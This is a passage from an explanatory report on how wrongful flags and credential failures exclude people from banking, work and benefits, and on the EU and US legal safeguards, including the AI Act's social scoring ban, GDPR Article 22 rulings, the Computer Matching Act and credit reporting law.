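Estonia left the cards working for about nine weeks after it learned of the flaw. If it had suspended them in August, holders would have had no fix to install. The delay was risky, but as of April 2018 the authority knew of no one who had exploited the flaw.

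The suspension affected only electronic use. The bank SEB told customers in its notice *Eight steps to renew ID-card certificates* (2017) that the card would remain valid as a physical document but would no longer let them log in to online banking or sign documents.

Within a week, about 180,000 holders had renewed their cards' certificates, some 144,500 of them from their own computers, according to ERR News' *Ratas*. By the end of March, 494,000 cards had been repaired, 95 per cent of those in electronic use. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) credits this to remote repair and Estonia's ability to suspend certificates, whereas other countries had revoked theirs.

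The fallback worked less well. Estonians could log in with mobile-ID, a separate credential on their phones, but the number of users rose by only 26,000, to 160,000. Drawing on 32 interviews with people who handled the crisis, Valtna-Dvořák (2020) explains in *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* that activating mobile-ID required a working ID card, so anyone who had not set it up before the suspension had to go to a police office.

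Those offices were crowded with people who rarely used their cards electronically, which delayed others who needed theirs for work. Some interviewees wanted to give priority to doctors, notaries and judges, but another argued that the state should treat every holder equally.

Officials also didn't know which services depended on the card. When they asked public bodies earlier that year, only one reported even a mild dependency. During the crisis, they found that staff at some vital services had no other way to log in. One interviewee warned that a patient might die if a doctor could not open medical records.

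The authority concluded that, for most of nearly 5,000 services, handwritten signatures and in-person identity checks were no longer acceptable substitutes. A fallback therefore has to be accepted by services, and people must be able to activate and use it while the first credential is switched off.

A second credential also protects against some failures better than others. Mobile-ID avoided the faulty chip, but it would probably not help someone with a false flag in the population register, because both credentials identify the same person. Someone wrongly flagged needs an official who can examine other evidence.

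When a government shutdown took E-Verify offline from 1 to 9 October 2025, American employers could still inspect documents and complete the ordinary hiring form, although the Migration Policy Institute reports delays in confirming new employees. Offline checks are vulnerable to forged papers, which is one reason the government created E-Verify.

### Setting a service floor

A guaranteed minimum level of service protects people even when the flag is correct. It could let everyone receive wages, withdraw a limited amount of cash and keep a basic phone line, much as Singapore lets restricted customers continue banking at branches.

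The cost of the cash allowance is easy to limit. If a flagged customer may withdraw £200 a week and a review takes four weeks, a criminal could withdraw at most £800 during the review. With the detector in the earlier example, the same rule would keep cash available to between five and six honest customers for every criminal.

A criminal with 20 accounts could collect the minimum from each and withdraw £16,000. Applying the limit to each person instead of each account would prevent this, but banks would need a reliable way to recognise the same customer across accounts. A shared identifier could help, provided that a flag against it could not remove the customer's access to the minimum.

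## What the law requires before a flag may spread

European Union and United States law already requires some of these safeguards. The rules can apply when a flag is used in an unrelated part of someone's life, when an automated result leads to a refusal, when an agency is about to stop a benefit, and when a person would otherwise have no bank account. Most of them address errors or lawful penalties that go too far. They offer less protection against a government that sets out to exclude a group, because it can often create a legal exception for itself.

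### The European ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of artificial intelligence since February 2025. One of them, in Article 5(1)(c), is social scoring. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out three conditions, all of which must hold before the ban applies:

1. Somebody markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
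2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted.
3. The score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment that either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

A score can be a label as well as a number, so an AI-generated "suspected fraud" mark could count as one. The ban can apply even when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. It can also apply when a human takes part in the decision, provided the AI's output plays an important enough role. The ban covers both companies and governments.

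In one of the Commission's examples, a government rates citizens on their social lives, online activity, purchases and how promptly they pay bills, and people with low scores struggle to borrow, travel, rent or find work. In another, a city blacklists residents for offences as small as returning library books late. In a third, which resembles a real scandal in the Netherlands, a tax office stops childcare benefits after profiling parents by low income and dual nationality.

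The main exception is for lawful evaluation with a specific purpose. Credit scoring, fraud detection and police work can continue if they use relevant data and their consequences are justified and proportionate. If a regulator investigates, the organisation has to show that it meets these conditions.

### Which flags the ban would catch

The table applies the guidelines to flags like those in earlier sections. The guidelines are not binding, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) points out, so a court could decide differently.

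| Flag | Does the ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's AI model flags a customer after months of payments, and other banks ask her for more proof | Probably not | Fraud prevention, with relevant data and a mild consequence |
| A railway refuses her a ticket because of the same flag | Yes on the Act's wording, less clearly on the Commission's reading | Her payments have nothing to do with train travel |
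| Every bank closes her accounts because the model finds her payments slightly unusual | Possibly | The contexts are related, but the response may be disproportionate |
| A credit bureau confuses her name with a listed person's | Probably not | Comparing two names does not evaluate her behaviour |
| An official records her as dead | No | There is no AI system and no score |
| A judge bars her from flying over a debt | Probably not | The judge decides, without an AI score |

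The railway case is uncertain because the Act and the Commission's guidelines emphasise different contexts. Under the Act, the question is whether the bad treatment occurs in a context unrelated to the data's origin, as it does with the railway. The guidelines add that the data should come from a context unrelated to the scoring, as when a tax office examines taxpayers' social habits. A bank that scores its own customers' payments might therefore fall outside the ban, even if a railway later misuses the score.

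The ban would also not cover some of the most harmful flags in this account. Pakistan's blocked cards, the American death entries and Rahinah Ibrahim's watchlist record all cut people off from several services without any AI scoring. Even the red health codes in Zhengzhou might have fallen outside it, because officials chose whom to mark.

### Using data for a new purpose

Data protection law applies whether or not anyone uses AI. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for a specified purpose and may not later use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. To judge compatibility, it has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person. A phone company can more easily justify reporting an unpaid bill to a credit agency than to a railway.

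The person's consent can override this limit, and so can a law that is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as public security or preventing crime. A parliament can therefore authorise a state registry to share its flags widely, although courts can still review whether the law goes too far.

When a German court releases a bankrupt person from their remaining debts, a public register shows this for six months. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had copied such entries and kept them for three years. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency may not keep its copy of such a flag for longer than the public register does. The court based this on the balance between the agency's interests and the person's, rather than on purpose limitation.

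The GDPR also lets someone who disputes the accuracy of data ask the organisation to stop using it while it checks. The organisation can refuse if it needs the data to protect another person's rights or for an important public interest, and a bank worried about fraud would probably try to rely on one of these grounds. After correcting or deleting data, an organisation must tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But the recipients do not have to confirm that they have corrected or deleted their copies.

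### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In each case, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

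In a case about a woman known as OQ, the CJEU (2023), the EU's Court of Justice, closed an apparent loophole for decisions in which one company calculates a score and another refuses the customer. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

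The Court rejected that argument and ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If the Court had accepted the argument, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had not made a decision, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

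The same reasoning could apply to a flag that many services consult. In the earlier service-days example, the bank always acted on the flag, the employer did so four times in five, and the transport company one time in five. The flag would probably count as a decision because the bank always acted on it, but not if the transport company were its only user. The employer's use is harder to classify because the Court did not set a percentage.

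A case stays within Article 22 if a bank employee simply follows the score. It may fall outside if an official creates the flag, unless the official merely approves what the computer suggests. HMRC made this kind of argument when it said that its staff had decided on each child benefit suspension. A person flagged by a hurried official can therefore have fewer rights under Article 22 than a person flagged by software.

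### What an explanation must contain

In 2025 the same court considered what a company must tell someone about an automated decision. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

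The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of the judgment, explains that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, it might help a flagged phone customer to learn that the company would have kept her line open if its records had not listed three other lines at her address. She could then show that those lines belonged to a previous tenant.

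A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A national law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. These rules would help people whose bank or credit agency refuses to explain a score, but only after the refusal.

### The European proposal to loosen these rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. One would rewrite Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, says the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions and make such decisions easier. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, explains that under that draft companies could more easily have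 claimed that a contract made an automated decision necessary.

National governments removed the rewrite of Article 22 from their first draft in early 2026, according to EDRi. After several more drafts, the version in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. The governments agreed their position in October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February, and the two sides will then negotiate. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form, but the final law could change it.

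A less prominent amendment could make flags harder to discover. The first draft would have let organisations refuse a request for personal data if they could show that the person had an "abusive intention". EDRi wants the law to state that a broad or exploratory request is not abusive, because people often do not know what an organisation holds about them. Such requests also have uses beyond privacy, and Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights at work (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*).

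### American rules on matching benefit records

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but one of its older laws is stricter about timing. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers federal agencies that compare databases to check whether people qualify for federal benefits. If a match suggests that someone does not qualify, the agency must do three things before it cuts the payment:

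1. It must independently verify the information. If the match concerns money or property, this includes checking the amount, whether the person could actually use it, and when.
2. It must tell the person what it found and how to contest it.
3. It must wait until the programme's own deadline for a response has passed, or for 30 days if there is none.

Under such a law, an Indian state could not have stopped Bismillah Bee's food only because software had linked her husband to somebody else's car. Britain's tax authority would have had to ask families about their travel before suspending their child benefit, instead of afterwards.

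An agency's internal oversight board can waive the verification for a narrow class of reliable data on federal benefit payments. An agency may also act before the notice period ends if waiting would threaten public health or safety.

The larger gaps are in who and what the law covers. As part of the Privacy Act, it protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents. It exempts many comparisons made for tax, law enforcement and intelligence purposes and, since 2016, those made by agencies' inspectors general. It does not apply when a private company decides to close an account or dismiss a worker. E-Verify gives workers notice and time to object under separate rules.

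Because of these gaps, the Act's requirements for verification and notice probably did not apply to the false death entries of April 2025. The people affected had entered the country under a temporary programme, so they were generally neither citizens nor permanent residents. The entries also came from a list of names that the homeland security department supplied, not from a comparison of databases to check benefits. Even if the requirements did not apply, that did not make it lawful to record living people as dead.

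In March 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. That June, the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a team set up to cut federal spending, see Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued. Neither order repealed the matching law, and seeing a record is different from flagging it. But as officials become able to search more databases together, it matters more whether they treat a search as a "matching program" under the Act.

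### American rules on credit reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that compile reports on consumers for lenders, employers, landlords and others. These reporting companies must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". A business that refuses someone because of a report must say so, name the company that supplied it, and explain how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. An employer must give the applicant a copy before acting on the report.

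The reporting company normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, or 45 if the consumer sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete anything that is wrong or cannot be verified. If the consumer asks, it must also notify any business she names that received the report in the previous six months, and any employer she names that received it in the previous two years. The law therefore requires retraction, but the consumer has to start the process. The company may also reject a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous.

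In the TransUnion case, which tested the law's accuracy rule, a jury found that the company had not taken reasonable steps to avoid false terrorist alerts. The Supreme Court rejected the claims of people whose alerts had never reached a business. They could still dispute the alerts with the company, but they could not win damages in federal court, which weakens the incentive to remove false flags before they spread.

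A person's rights also depend on how the information reaches the company that acts on it. If a credit bureau reports a living customer as dead and a lender refuses her, the lender must tell her where the information came from. A bank that checks the government's death file itself has weaker duties to explain. The Act also does not generally cover a bank's own records of its dealings with a customer, so a bank that closes an account after its own software flags a payment need not send such a notice.

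### The right to a basic bank account

A 2014 EU directive also gives anyone legally resident in the EU, including homeless people and asylum seekers, the right to a basic payment account. The holder can deposit and withdraw cash, pay by direct debit or transfer, and use a payment card, but the bank does not have to offer credit. A bank must open the account or refuse within ten working days of receiving a complete application.

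A bank can refuse to open an account for someone who already has one in the same country. It must refuse if opening the account would break anti-money-laundering rules. It must normally give its reasons in writing, but not if doing so would conflict with those rules or with national security.

The money laundering exception most harms the people who most need the account. A customer with a false fraud flag may look like a money launderer to every bank that sees the flag, and each bank may believe it cannot tell her why it refused her. The directive requires an actual breach of the rules, so a bank should not refuse her merely because checking her would be expensive. But if the bank gives no reasons, she cannot easily show that it applied the wrong test.

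Basic accounts are also harder for a bank to close than ordinary ones. The bank may close one only on listed grounds, such as deliberate use for a crime, false information in the application or two years without a transaction. It must give two months' notice before closing an account for inactivity, but it can close one immediately when it alleges a crime or false information, so an innocent customer can lose access before she has a chance to respond.

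The international judges under American sanctions should still be entitled to a bank account if they live in the EU, because an American sanctions listing does not in itself show that the account would break European money laundering law. But they may not have a working card if the bank issues its cards through Visa or Mastercard.

### How late the remedies arrive

The following table shows whether people normally keep the service while they dispute a flag.

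| Rule | What must happen first | Service during the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Act | The agency verifies the flag and gives notice | Kept until the notice period ends |
| GDPR limit on disputed data | The person challenges the data's accuracy | Not guaranteed, even if the organisation stops using the data |
| GDPR Article 22 | The organisation finds a valid exception | Usually lost if it decides that it has one |
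| Credit reporting, employers | The employer sends a copy of the report | The employer need not hold the job open |
| Credit reporting, lenders | Nothing until after the refusal | Lost |
| Basic account | The person applies to a bank | No account until one accepts |

The European court cases lasted far longer than the one month that the GDPR normally gives an organisation to answer a request for data. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and it rejected her complaint in June 2020. The Court of Justice ruled in her favour on the main legal question in December 2023, more than five years after she complained. The case still had to return to the German court, which would decide whether German law provided a valid exception. SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score by then.

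The Austrian customer had already won a final judgment and was trying to have it enforced when the Vienna court referred her case to the Court of Justice in February 2022. The Court ruled three years later. Over those three years, the phone contract would have cost her about €360, far less than most people would have to pay a lawyer.

These are unusually hard cases, and ordinary complaints may end much sooner. But delays also follow rulings that seem clear. For years before the 2026 rulings, Pakistani courts had required notice before a card was blocked, and Ibrahim waited nine years after her arrest for an order to correct every copy of her record. American workers are at least entitled to their wages while they contest an E-Verify mismatch.
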